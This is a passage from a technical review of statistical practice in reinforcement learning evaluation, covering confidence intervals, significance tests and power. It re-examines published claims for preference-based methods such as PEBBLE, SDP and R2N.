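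On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20, because the first three runs agreed with each other but not with the next 17. With normally distributed scores and $t$ intervals, this would happen only about 4% of the time for any one method and task, and less often for an average over eight methods. Rare outcomes that the first three seeds missed are therefore a more likely cause than ordinary luck. A researcher who stopped at three seeds would have seen only the narrow interval and had no warning of the problem.

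This is also a reason not to add runs only when an interval looks wide. That rule stops early when the first few runs agree by chance, so its intervals tend to be too narrow and contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level implies.

### Intervals for single runs

A confidence interval shrinks towards a point as runs accumulate, even for an erratic method. Someone who will train only one agent needs to know the likely range of results from a single run, which the tolerance intervals mentioned earlier provide.

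Patterson and colleagues illustrate the difference between confidence and tolerance intervals with 50 runs of DQN on Mountain Car. The confidence interval for the mean was already narrow, but the tolerance interval for 90% of runs was much wider, and more runs would only locate it more accurately.

To construct one without assuming a particular distribution, researchers take percentiles of the observed scores and widen them to allow for the limited number of runs. The widest range they can reach this way is from the lowest score to the highest. For continuous scores, the share of all runs that this range contains, with 95% confidence, is:

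| Runs | Guaranteed share of all possible runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 46 | 90% |

B-Pref's main experiments use ten runs per task, which is too few to give a distribution-free range for 90% of runs. A tolerance interval that assumes normally distributed scores needs far fewer runs, but it would be misleading on tasks where each run either succeeds or fails.

### New tasks, new labels and new reference scores

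The stratified bootstrap resamples runs and holds the tasks fixed. Its interval reflects how much the results might vary if researchers repeated the experiment on the same tasks. Even a narrow interval is no evidence about results on other tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version that resamples tasks as well as runs, to estimate how the score would change with a different set of tasks. They applied it to 55 Atari games and got much wider intervals, because scores differ far more between games than between runs of one game. It can be used even with one or two runs per game, since most of the interval's width then comes from differences between games.

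On four tasks the result is hardly usable. The table shows three intervals for method A's overall mean of 0.74.

| Question | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same four tasks | Stratified bootstrap | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| New tasks | Bootstrap of the four task means | 0.56 to 0.93 |
| New tasks | $t$ interval from the four task means | 0.40 to 1.09 |

Resampling four task means has the same weakness as resampling four runs, so the middle interval is too narrow. The $t$ interval corrects for this, but it extends above the maximum score of 1.

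To generalise from a sample of tasks, researchers need a population that the sample represents. Lee and colleagues selected Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk, Button Press and Sweep Into rather than drawing them at random from all control problems. Treating these tasks as random gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the selection, but the 95% in the confidence interval can't be interpreted literally. Treating them as fixed is more defensible for a suite of four, provided that the claim is limited to those four.

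The interval also omits variation from anything else held constant across the runs, such as a shared set of human labels. If an experiment has several label sets, researchers can include the variation between them by first drawing label sets with replacement and then drawing runs within each. The interval also leaves out the error in an estimated reference score unless researchers resample the reference runs in the first step.

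Uncertainty from hyperparameter tuning is harder to include in a confidence interval. Patterson and colleagues suggest keeping all the runs from the hyperparameter search, repeatedly resampling them within each setting, and recording the best setting's average each time. The spread of these values includes the uncertainty about which setting is best, without requiring new training runs. However, each value is a maximum over noisy averages, so the whole interval is shifted upwards.

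## Deciding whether one method beats another

The claim that method A beats method B is about the difference between their averages, which has its own uncertainty. Separate confidence intervals for the two averages don't directly show that uncertainty. Readers who compare two shaded bands by eye can miss a real difference or see one that the runs don't support.

### Overlapping intervals and the interval for a difference

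Suppose two 95% intervals just touch. For the true averages to be equal, A's estimate would have to be too high by its full margin and B's too low by its full margin. Both rarely happen at once, so the uncertainty of the gap is smaller than the two margins added together. Write $v = s^2/N$ for the squared standard error of a method's average. The 95% interval for the difference, known as Welch's interval, is

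$$(\bar x_A - \bar x_B) \pm t_\nu \sqrt{v_A + v_B}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{(v_A + v_B)^2}{\dfrac{v_A^2}{N_A - 1} + \dfrac{v_B^2}{N_B - 1}}$$

The degrees of freedom $\nu$ determine the multiplier $t_\nu$. If both methods have five runs and the same spread, $\nu$ is 8 and the multiplier is 2.31.

Li, Kethireddy and Das's results on Sweep Into with 10% wrong labels show how much this matters. Over five runs each, RIME averaged 3,467 with a standard deviation of 1,219, and PEBBLE averaged 850 with a standard deviation of 934. The separate $t$ intervals run from 1,953 to 4,981 and from −310 to 2,010, so they overlap. The interval for the difference runs from about 1,010 to 4,220, well clear of zero. (It assumes roughly normal scores, which is doubtful on this task.)

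The next table shows how far apart two averages must be to count as different under each criterion. The unit is the standard error of one average, assumed equal for both methods.

| Runs per method | Separate 95% intervals stop overlapping | 95% interval for the difference excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

With few runs, requiring confidence intervals to separate is far too strict. Patterson and colleagues accept separated intervals as evidence of a difference but warn that this criterion has low power, so it often misses real differences. Bands of one standard error are too lenient. They separate when the averages are two standard errors apart, and with five runs per method, two methods with the same true average show a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

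To compare two methods across several tasks, researchers repeatedly resample each method's runs within each task, compute each method's summary score, and take the difference. The percentiles of these differences give a confidence interval. In the invented table from the opening section, A leads B by 0.04 and wins on all four tasks, but the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.14.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated such intervals for median scores on Atari 100k with five runs per game. The interval for DrQ's lead over DER ran from 0.01 to 0.21, while the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. SPR's lead over DER was also unclear with 5 to 15 runs, but larger samples confirmed it, so concluding "no improvement" from the smaller samples would have been wrong.

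Patterson and colleagues suggest pairing runs that share a seed, because both agents may then face the same difficult starting position. The variance of the difference between paired scores is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Pairing helps only if $\rho$ is clearly positive. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were barely correlated, and two different methods are unlikely to do better. Without correlation, pairing five runs with five runs gains nothing and raises the multiplier from 2.31 to 2.78. Pairing makes more sense offline if an experiment has several label sets and trains both methods on each, because a helpful set may then raise both scores.

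### The probability of improvement

A difference in averages doesn't show how often a user who trains one agent with each method would get the better result from A. The probability of improvement answers that question. For one task, researchers compare every run of A with every run of B, and count a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0:

$$P(A_m > B_m) = \frac{1}{N_A N_B} \sum_{i=1}^{N_A} \sum_{j=1}^{N_B} S(a_{m,i},\, b_{m,j})$$

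Here $S$ is the value of one comparison. The overall figure is the average over tasks. In the invented table, each task allows nine comparisons:

| Task | A's wins, counting ties as half | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 7.5 of 9 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Button Press | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| Sweep Into | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.74 |

A bootstrap interval for the average extends from about 0.5 to 0.95, and such intervals are too narrow when they are based on three runs. The two methods could therefore be equally good.

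The measure depends only on the order of scores within a task, so dividing both methods' scores by the same reference value doesn't change it. An error in that value, which can reverse a ranking by mean, therefore has no effect. However, the measure ignores the size of a win. Suppose A scores 0.90 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while B always scores 0.80. A wins 80% of the comparisons but has the lower mean, 0.72. Someone who can retrain after a failure might still choose A.

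If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation across runs, the probability of improvement depends on the gap between their averages, measured in those standard deviations. A gap of half a standard deviation gives a probability of 0.64, a gap of one gives 0.76, and a gap of two gives 0.92.

Agarwal and colleagues call a result statistically significant if the estimate is above 0.5 and its interval excludes 0.5. They also cite a criterion under which a result is meaningful if the upper end of the interval is above 0.75. This criterion is weak on its own because a wide interval from a few runs meets it easily, as the invented comparison does with three runs per task.

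### Rank distributions and the 2021 re-evaluations

With more than two methods, a bootstrap can show how reliable each position in a ranking is. Researchers resample every method's runs on a task, rank the methods by their resampled averages, and repeat this many times. For example, a table of means would list the invented method A as the winner on Sweep Into, but it comes first in only about 65% of resamples.

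Agarwal and colleagues used 200,000 resamples to re-examine nine methods that learn from camera images on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. All but one had been reported to improve on at least one of the others. When the calculation included variation between runs, most did not consistently rank above the methods they had been reported to beat, and no method was reliably ahead on every task. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

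That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. An insecure rank means that the runs don't establish an improvement, but there may still have been one. The main rank distributions are also averaged over the six tasks, so a method that is certain to come first on three tasks and last on the other three looks the same as one that could come first or last on any of them. The paper also provides separate distributions for each task, which can distinguish the two cases.

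The probability of improvement was calculated for pairs of methods on Procgen in which one had been reported to beat the other, using 16 games and ten runs per game. Several of the reported improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. UCB-DrAC, which alters the agent's images during training, had only a 40% to 50% probability of beating PLR, which chooses the levels an agent practises on.

A probability of improvement of 60% means that one run of A beats one run of B in six cases out of ten. It does not measure confidence that A is better, and with enough data researchers can be almost certain of such a modest advantage. If two methods were equally good, an experiment with 16 games and ten runs would rarely produce an estimate above 57%. With four tasks, chance alone can take the estimate up to about 63% with ten runs per task, 69% with five and 75% with three. The 40% to 50% for UCB-DrAC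 is therefore evidence against the claim, while 60% or 70% on Procgen may well reflect a small but real gain.

### The dispute over significance tests

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that two methods perform equally well. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

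Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because they reduce the evidence to a yes or a no, which readers often misinterpret. A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. Some preference-based work still uses these tests. Rajaram and colleagues, for example, apply a signed-rank test to SARA's results.

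In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) argued for using statistical tests, but also showed that a test can report a significant difference by chance. They compared two sets of five runs on a simulated running task, both from the same algorithm, DDPG. Welch's $t$-test, which checks whether Welch's interval excludes zero, still gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564.

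In a second example, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They estimated that a test with five runs each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time. When they repeated the comparison with ten runs each, the difference was significant, so treating the first result as "no difference" would have meant abandoning the better method.

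Advocates of significance tests and of confidence intervals disagree less than it seems, because Welch's 95% interval excludes zero exactly when Welch's test gives a p-value below 0.05. The interval also shows how large the difference could be. Intervals from −0.01 to 0.02 and from −0.30 to 0.35 are both "not significant", but the first shows that any difference in success rate is tiny, while the second is consistent with a large advantage for either method.

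Researchers who do use a test need one that works with few runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares several tests in simulations, using scores with known averages, and counts the false positives. The paper recommends Welch's test, whose false positive rate stayed closest to the intended 5%, although it reached about 10% when one method's scores were strongly skewed. It advises against a bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs, but it evaluates that test only on single tasks, not on the pooled summaries for which Agarwal and colleagues recommend it.

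The Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the runs of both methods together, also produced many false positives in the simulations when the two methods' score distributions had different shapes. More runs made this worse. The test's statistic counts how often a run of one method beats a run of the other, and the probability of improvement is calculated from the same count. If method A usually wins narrowly but sometimes fails badly, the two methods can have equal averages and still differ in how often they win. Detecting that difference is a false positive if the test is meant to compare averages, but a correct result if it is meant to assess the probability of improvement.

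### The smallest p-value a design allows

Tests that use only ranks or signs have a limited number of possible outcomes, so their p-values cannot fall below a certain minimum, however clear the result is. The signed-rank test ranks the per-task differences between two methods by size, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With four tasks there are 16 sign patterns, and the two most extreme, all positive and all negative, have a combined probability of 2/16. For $M$ tasks, the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^M$.

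A Mann-Whitney test comparing $N$ runs of one method with $N$ runs of another gives its smallest two-sided p-value when every run of one method beats every run of the other. That p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose $N$ runs out of $2N$.

| Design | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Signed-rank test over 4 tasks | 0.125 |
| Signed-rank test over 5 tasks | 0.063 |
| Signed-rank test over 6 tasks | 0.031 |
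| Signed-rank test over 8 tasks | 0.008 |
| Mann-Whitney test, 3 runs against 3 | 0.10 |
| Mann-Whitney test, 4 runs against 4 | 0.029 |
| Mann-Whitney test, 5 runs against 5 | 0.008 |

A two-sided signed-rank test over B-Pref's four tasks can never reach the 5% level, however many runs each task has, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.125. With six tasks it can, but only if the same method wins on all six, and six tiny wins give the same p-value as six large ones. A one-sided test halves the p-value, but it is legitimate only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results, and with four tasks the minimum is still 0.063.

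The limit comes from treating each task as one observation. Researchers can instead compare runs within each task and add up the wins, but the result then applies to new runs on the same tasks, not to new tasks. With three runs per method on four tasks, there are 160,000 ways to assign the runs to the two methods, so the minimum possible p-value is no longer a concern. For the invented table, this kind of test gives a p-value of roughly 0.06, even though A wins on every task.

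Success counts are limited in a similar way. If one method solves a task in five out of five runs and another in two out of five, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, which is the probability of a split at least that uneven if both methods were equally likely to succeed.

### Many comparisons

A paper that compares two equally good methods in many settings will probably find a significant difference somewhere. With $k$ independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

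$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If two methods perform equally well and each comparison is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% for four tasks and 71% for the 24 combinations of task and teacher in B-Pref. Testing several query budgets, or comparing a new method against several competitors, raises this chance further.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Colas and colleagues recommend it. With 24 tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.0021. A Mann-Whitney test can't produce a value that low with five or six runs per method, even if the methods' scores don't overlap, so each method needs at least seven. A correction this strict will miss many real differences. Researchers can avoid most of this loss by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the average over all tasks with one teacher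 and one budget, and treating the rest as exploration.

Learning curves raise the same issue, because researchers can compare two methods at every evaluation. Colas and colleagues give the example of calling one method better if at least 50 of the last 100 evaluations show a significant difference. If the methods are equal and each test has a 5% error rate, five evaluations will be significant on average. The chance of 50 or more is therefore at most 5/50, or 10%, even if neighbouring evaluations are strongly correlated. Testing each evaluation at 2.5% lowers this limit to 5%.

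Comparisons of two methods on several settings of one task tend to agree, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Studies of wrong labels often run each task with, for example, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped. If method A does better than method B on Walker-walk for reasons unrelated to the labels, perhaps because its learning rate suits the walker's body, it will tend to win at all four levels. Those four wins provide little more evidence than one would about how A would do on another task.

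Suppose a paper tests two tasks at four error levels and A wins in all eight settings. A signed-rank test on eight supposedly independent tasks gives a p-value of 0.008. With the two actual tasks, the smallest possible value is 0.5. If the differences between methods have a correlation of $\rho$ across the $L$ levels of one task, those levels carry about as much information as

$$\frac{L}{1 + (L-1)\rho}$$

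independent tasks. For four levels and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.2. A safer analysis first averages the difference over all levels of a task and then counts each task once. Results at separate levels remain useful for a different purpose, which is to show whether A's advantage grows as the labels get worse.

### How many runs a difference requires

Before an experiment, researchers can calculate how many runs they need to detect a difference of a given size. If both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true difference is $\delta$, the number of runs per method on one task is

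$$N \approx \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four out of five such experiments would detect the difference. With a standard deviation of 0.3 in success rate and a difference of 0.1, the formula gives about 141 runs per method. If the same difference exists on each of four tasks, averaging over them reduces this to about 36 runs per method on each task.

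| True difference in success rate | Runs per method, one task | Runs per method and task, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 4 |

The last column applies only if the effect is the same on every task. If A is better by 0.1 on one task and no better on the other three, the average difference is 0.025, and detecting it takes about 565 runs per task. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation.

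Simulations by Colas and colleagues in 2019 show that small experiments have little power. The table gives the share of experiments in which Welch's test detected a true difference between two normal distributions.

| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |

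Colas and colleagues ran SAC and another widely used algorithm, TD3, 192 times each on one running task and found a difference of 0.93 standard deviations. With only five runs of each, they would usually have missed it.

Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and five runs per method on one task, an observed difference must be at least about 0.44 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.1, a significant result will typically overstate it at least fourfold. Researchers who plan a follow-up study around the published difference will choose far too few runs.

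The formula requires a value for $\sigma$, usually estimated from a pilot study, and a small pilot can badly underestimate it. In an example from Colas and colleagues, five pilot runs could plausibly give an estimate of 0.6 when the true standard deviation is 1. The researchers would then plan 7 runs when they need 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most preference-based papers use for their final results.

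*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found in its experiments that bootstrap intervals for comparing algorithms over a set of environments became trustworthy only with at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment. It estimates that this takes 20 to 50 times more computing. Even valid intervals often overlapped, although intervals for the differences between algorithms might have separated some of them. About ten runs per game were enough in the Atari check, so the number needed depends on the algorithms, the tasks and the summary statistic.

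### Four verdicts on a published claim

A published claim that method A beats method B can receive one of four verdicts. The first check is whether the paper allows a comparison. If it does, the verdict depends on the 95% interval for A's score minus B's, where higher scores are better.

| Verdict | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Holds | The whole interval lies above zero |
| Unresolved | The interval contains zero |
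| Reversed | The whole interval lies below zero |
| Cannot be checked | The paper lacks the information for an interval, or scored the two methods by different rules |

The claim determines which interval to use. For a claim about one task, it is the interval for that task. For an overall claim, it is the interval for the difference between the two means of task means. With at least ten runs per task and access to the individual scores, the stratified bootstrap is suitable. In other cases, Welch's interval works from published averages, standard deviations and numbers of runs. The overall difference has a standard error of

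$$\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( \frac{s_{A,m}^2}{N_{A,m}} + \frac{s_{B,m}^2}{N_{B,m}} \right)}$$

and the formula for $\nu$ extends to all tasks by summing over them in the numerator and the denominator.

If a paper claims that method A beats method B on every task, the confidence interval for A's score minus B's has to lie above zero on each one. This claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it fails if even one interval does not lie above zero. If the paper instead reports only that A won on particular tasks, it has to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tasks compared, including those where A lost.

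Readers cannot check a claim that one method beats another if the paper omits the number of runs or the spread between them, or doesn't explain what its "±" means. The same applies if one method's score comes from its last checkpoint and the other's from its best, since the difference then includes an unknown bias. CURL's claim to beat DER would have been uncheckable for this reason until Agarwal and colleagues ran both methods under the same rule.

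Even when one method reliably beats another, the cause may be unequal tuning. Patterson and colleagues show a new method far outperforming DQN on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task, when DQN uses settings from another environment. DQN improves greatly after retuning. A paper's finding that one method beats another therefore applies only to the implementations, settings, tasks, teacher and query budget it tested.

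The overall difference between the invented methods A and B is 0.04, with a Welch interval from −0.14 to 0.22, so whether A is better remains unresolved. If the true difference is 0.04, confirming it with 80% probability would take about 60 runs per method on each task.

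## Which rankings of online methods hold up

Four papers on online methods report their runs in enough detail to apply the four verdicts. Lee and colleagues compare PEBBLE with PrefPPO on B-Pref. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) introduces SDP, which gives the reward model examples of poor behaviour before the teacher answers any queries. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) introduces R2N, which helps a method ignore irrelevant inputs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduce PBRR, which repairs hand-written reward functions. They later tripled their number of runs to check its lead.

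These four papers are a convenience sample. All report intervals or significance tests, which many papers omit, so their claims are probably more reliable than average. None is a field-wide re-evaluation like the one Agarwal and colleagues carried out for Atari. Three older methods, SURF, RUNE and MRN, appear only in other researchers' re-runs, so the verdicts don't apply to their original experiments.

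Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024, but they looked at who gave the preferences, not how many runs each paper used. Fewer than half of the papers tested their methods with people other than the authors. The papers that introduced PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, MRN and RIME did not.

### What the papers report

| Work | Tasks | Runs per task | Error bars | Score | Printed as numbers? |
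|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref | 4 | 10 | 95% bootstrap interval for the IQM | Normalised return or success rate at convergence | No, graphs only |
| SDP | 9 | 5 | 95% interval for the mean | Final score and area under the learning curve | Yes |
| R2N | 5 | 14 in the main comparison, 5 elsewhere | Standard error | Final score and area under the learning curve | Yes |
| PBRR | 4 | 3, later 9 | Standard error, later 95% bootstrap interval for the IQM | Return after each update of the reward function | No, graphs only |

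None of the papers selects the best checkpoint, which removes a common source of bias. However, they don't report scores for individual runs, so the intervals below for SDP and R2N are Welch intervals calculated from the reported means and error bars.

The four papers also report results task by task and count wins or significant differences, rather than combining tasks into one score. Comparing the methods overall therefore requires averaging the reported task means first.

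### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues conclude that PEBBLE outperforms PrefPPO in most environments, with especially large gains on the two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with the two teachers that give wrong answers. On Quadruped-walk, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, even though the Oracle answers every query and never declares a tie.

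Each bootstrap interval in B-Pref uses ten runs from a single environment and teacher, so its coverage is probably below the stated 95%. Intervals that don't overlap are still good evidence of a difference between methods for that environment and teacher. Two intervals stop overlapping when the averages are about 3.7 standard errors apart, whereas Welch's interval for the difference excludes zero at 3.0. If the intervals overlap, the methods may or may not differ.

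The claim about "most environments" cannot be checked from the reported results. It is a count over many combinations of task and teacher, and without printed scores readers cannot compute an interval for the overall difference. This is a shortcoming of the reporting, not evidence against PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with enough computing time could repeat the experiment.

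### Adding SDP to four methods

SDP uses behaviour that is almost certainly bad. Muslimani and Taylor run a random policy for 50,000 steps and label every step with the lowest possible reward. They train the reward model to predict those labels, add the steps to the agent's stored experience, and let the agent practise briefly so that the first queries include new behaviour. The chosen preference-based method then runs as usual.

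SDP was added to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and MRN (which fits its reward model through two-level optimisation) and tested on nine tasks. In each of the 36 comparisons, the method had the same number of queries with and without SDP. SDP significantly improved either the final score or the area under the learning curve in 23 of them, and never made a method significantly worse.

The printed error bars are too narrow. SURF's success rate on Drawer-open, 20.0 ± 35.06, shows how they were calculated. Each of the five runs was scored on ten episodes, so its success rate is a multiple of 10%, and the only scores that fit are one run at 100% and four at zero. The margin of 35.06 is 1.96 standard errors, calculated with a standard deviation that divides by five instead of four. The $t$ interval for the same scores has a margin of 55.5. The published "95%" intervals are therefore 63% as wide as they should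 be, and they cover the true mean about 85% of the time if scores are normally distributed.

The p-values do not have this problem, but they come from one-sided tests. On Cartpole-swingup, where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it, PEBBLE scored 226.4 ± 136.35 with 48 queries and SDP + PEBBLE scored 533.94 ± 57.71. The reported p-value is 0.007, while a two-sided Welch test gives about 0.013. The difference is 308, with a 95% interval from about 95 to 520, so SDP's advantage holds on this task.

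For final scores alone, 21 of the 36 differences are significant in one-sided tests and 16 in two-sided tests. If SDP had no effect, about two would be significant by chance.

Two pairs of p-values also appear to be swapped. On Door-unlock, SDP raised RUNE's success rate from 26% to 36% with a printed p-value of 0.02, and SURF's from 20% to 80% with a printed p-value of 0.354. Recalculating from the printed averages and margins gives 0.35 for RUNE and 0.02 for SURF. The p-values for RUNE and SURF on Window-open appear to be swapped too. Correcting the swaps would not change the number of significant results, but it would change which method SDP significantly improved on each task.

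To judge SDP overall, the nine tasks need a common scale. Returns in the DeepMind Control Suite have a maximum of 1,000, so dividing them by ten puts them on the same scale as success percentages. The averages over nine tasks are:

| Method | Alone | With SDP | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 29.0 | 62.7 | 33.7 | 23 to 44 |
| RUNE | 27.9 | 54.9 | 27.0 | 16 to 38 |
| SURF | 30.2 | 60.3 | 30.1 | 19 to 41 |
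| MRN | 34.8 | 64.9 | 30.1 | 17 to 43 |

All four claims hold even though each rests on only five runs per task, because the effect is so large that more precise estimates would hardly matter. However, the effect includes the benefit of 50,000 additional stored steps and of knowing the minimum reward, neither of which the original methods receive.

The average also hides differences between tasks. On Cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot has to run fast, SDP did not significantly improve the final score of any of the four methods. RUNE's success rate on Door-lock fell from 62% to 40%, but the uncertainty is so large that the drop could easily be chance.

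Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 human teachers, on Cartpole-swingup and on Pendulum-swingup, a similar task without the cart. Each participant taught one run of PEBBLE and one of SDP, so every run has its own set of answers, which avoids the problem of shared labels. SDP was significantly better on both tasks, in either final score or area under the curve. The study is small, with seven participants on one task and twelve on the other, but that can be enough to detect a large effect.

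The conclusion that SDP works equally well for different groups of people is much weaker. On Cartpole-swingup, runs taught by people with at least a bachelor's degree had an average area under the curve of 11,045, compared with 6,248 for people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma. The difference was not significant, but only three of the 16 participants were in the high school group, which is too few to show that education makes no difference.

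### The order of the older methods

SURF, RUNE and MRN came after PEBBLE and were designed to learn more from the same number of queries. Muslimani and Taylor gave all four methods the same query budget, so their results also test whether the newer methods are better.

| Comparison | Tasks on which the newer method has the higher mean | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRN minus PEBBLE | 6 of 9 | 5.8 | −6.6 to 18.2 |
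| SURF minus PEBBLE | 5 of 9 | 1.2 | −11.1 to 13.4 |
| RUNE minus PEBBLE | 4 of 9 | −1.2 | −12.2 to 9.9 |

All three comparisons are unresolved. The intervals are wide enough to include an advantage of 10 points or more for each of the newer methods except RUNE, whose interval ends just below 10 points.

Welch's interval excludes zero in only one of the 27 single-task comparisons with PEBBLE. In that comparison, MRN beat PEBBLE on Cheetah-run by 146 points of return, with an interval from about 39 to 253. If the methods were equally good, we would expect one or two such results among 27 comparisons. MRN's advantage on this task may be real, but it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

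The R2N experiments test SURF and RUNE a second time and more precisely, with 14 runs on each of five tasks. The observations included many irrelevant numbers, which made the tasks much harder to learn. On the same scale from 0 to 100, PEBBLE averaged 28.6, SURF 28.5 and RUNE 28.3. The interval for SURF's average minus PEBBLE's is −1.8 to 1.6, and the interval for RUNE's minus PEBBLE's is −2.0 to 1.3.

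These comparisons don't establish a ranking either, but they limit any overall difference in this setting to at most about two points, whereas the nine-task experiment could have missed a difference of ten. Near-equal averages can still hide differences on single tasks. On Walker-walk, SURF scored 284 and PEBBLE scored 341, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. SURF was slightly ahead on three other tasks.

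The evidence for RIME is stronger, at least on one task. In the noise study by Li, Kethireddy and Das, RIME had a clear lead over PEBBLE on Sweep Into when 10% of labels were wrong. SURF led PEBBLE by 582 points in the same experiment, but the interval, from about −1,250 to 2,420, includes zero.

### R2N and irrelevant inputs

Muslimani and colleagues made standard tasks harder by adding random numbers to what the agent observes. On Cheetah-run, for example, they expanded the observation from 17 numbers to 171, so 90% of it was noise. A household robot faces a similar problem when most of what it sees and hears has nothing to do with its task.

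R2N begins by removing 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward model. Every 100 training updates, it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the gradient is largest. Over time, the network keeps more connections to useful inputs than to noise. R2N treats the agent's own networks similarly.

| Method | Alone | With R2N | Difference | 95% interval |
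|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 28.6 | 40.3 | 11.7 | 9.5 to 13.9 |
| RUNE | 28.3 | 40.3 | 12.0 | 9.8 to 14.2 |
| SURF | 28.5 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 11.6 |

The claim that R2N helps holds for all three methods and on each task. Muslimani and colleagues found significant gains in final score in all 15 combinations of method and task, with p-values of 0.006 or less. Their tests are one-sided, but the p-values all stay below 0.05 when doubled.

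The percentage gains are less helpful. On Humanoid-stand, where a simulated human body has to stand up, R2N raised PEBBLE's return from 6 to 128 out of a possible 1,000, a gain of 1,943%. Both scores are poor, and the percentage is large mainly because PEBBLE learned almost nothing.

Unequal tuning may explain part of R2N's lead. Muslimani and colleagues tried five values for how often connections change and three for how many change at once, but left the older methods at their default settings. If the same runs were used both for tuning and for the reported results, R2N's scores would be biased upwards. On Cheetah-run, at least, R2N's average did not fall when they reported more runs. It was 385 with five runs and 405 with 14, while PEBBLE's stayed at 238.

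How much R2N helps depends on the amount of noise. The next table gives the final returns on Cheetah-run for five runs of each method. The printed p-values imply that the standard errors are about 11% too small, for the same reason as in the SDP paper, and the intervals correct for this.

| Share of inputs that are noise | PEBBLE | R2N + PEBBLE | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
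| 0% | 765 | 710 | −111 to 0 |
| 20% | 737 | 757 | −100 to 141 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 | −42 to 159 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 | 31 to 218 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 | 73 to 220 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 | 107 to 234 |

R2N is clearly better than PEBBLE from 70% noise upwards. Without noise, PEBBLE had the higher average, and the interval for the difference only just reaches zero. The printed p-value of 0.975 does not rule out a difference, because it comes from a one-sided test of whether R2N is better. A two-sided test of the same scores gives about 0.05, so R2N may well reduce performance somewhat when all inputs are relevant. Muslimani and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in noise-free environments, but also note that R2N was slightly worse on some tasks and better on Humanoid-stand.

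Another question is whether the network really has to keep changing its connections. Muslimani and colleagues compared R2N with four simpler ways of limiting connections, each added to PEBBLE and run five times per task:

| Alternative | How it limits connections | R2N's average lead | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | Switches off random connections during training | 13.1 | 8.1 to 18.0 | Holds |
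| L1 regularisation | Penalises large weights | 11.3 | 6.2 to 16.4 | Holds |
| SET | Replaces weak connections at random places | 6.2 | 1.3 to 11.0 | Holds |
| Static sparse training | Removes connections once, at the start | 4.3 | −0.7 to 9.2 | Unresolved |

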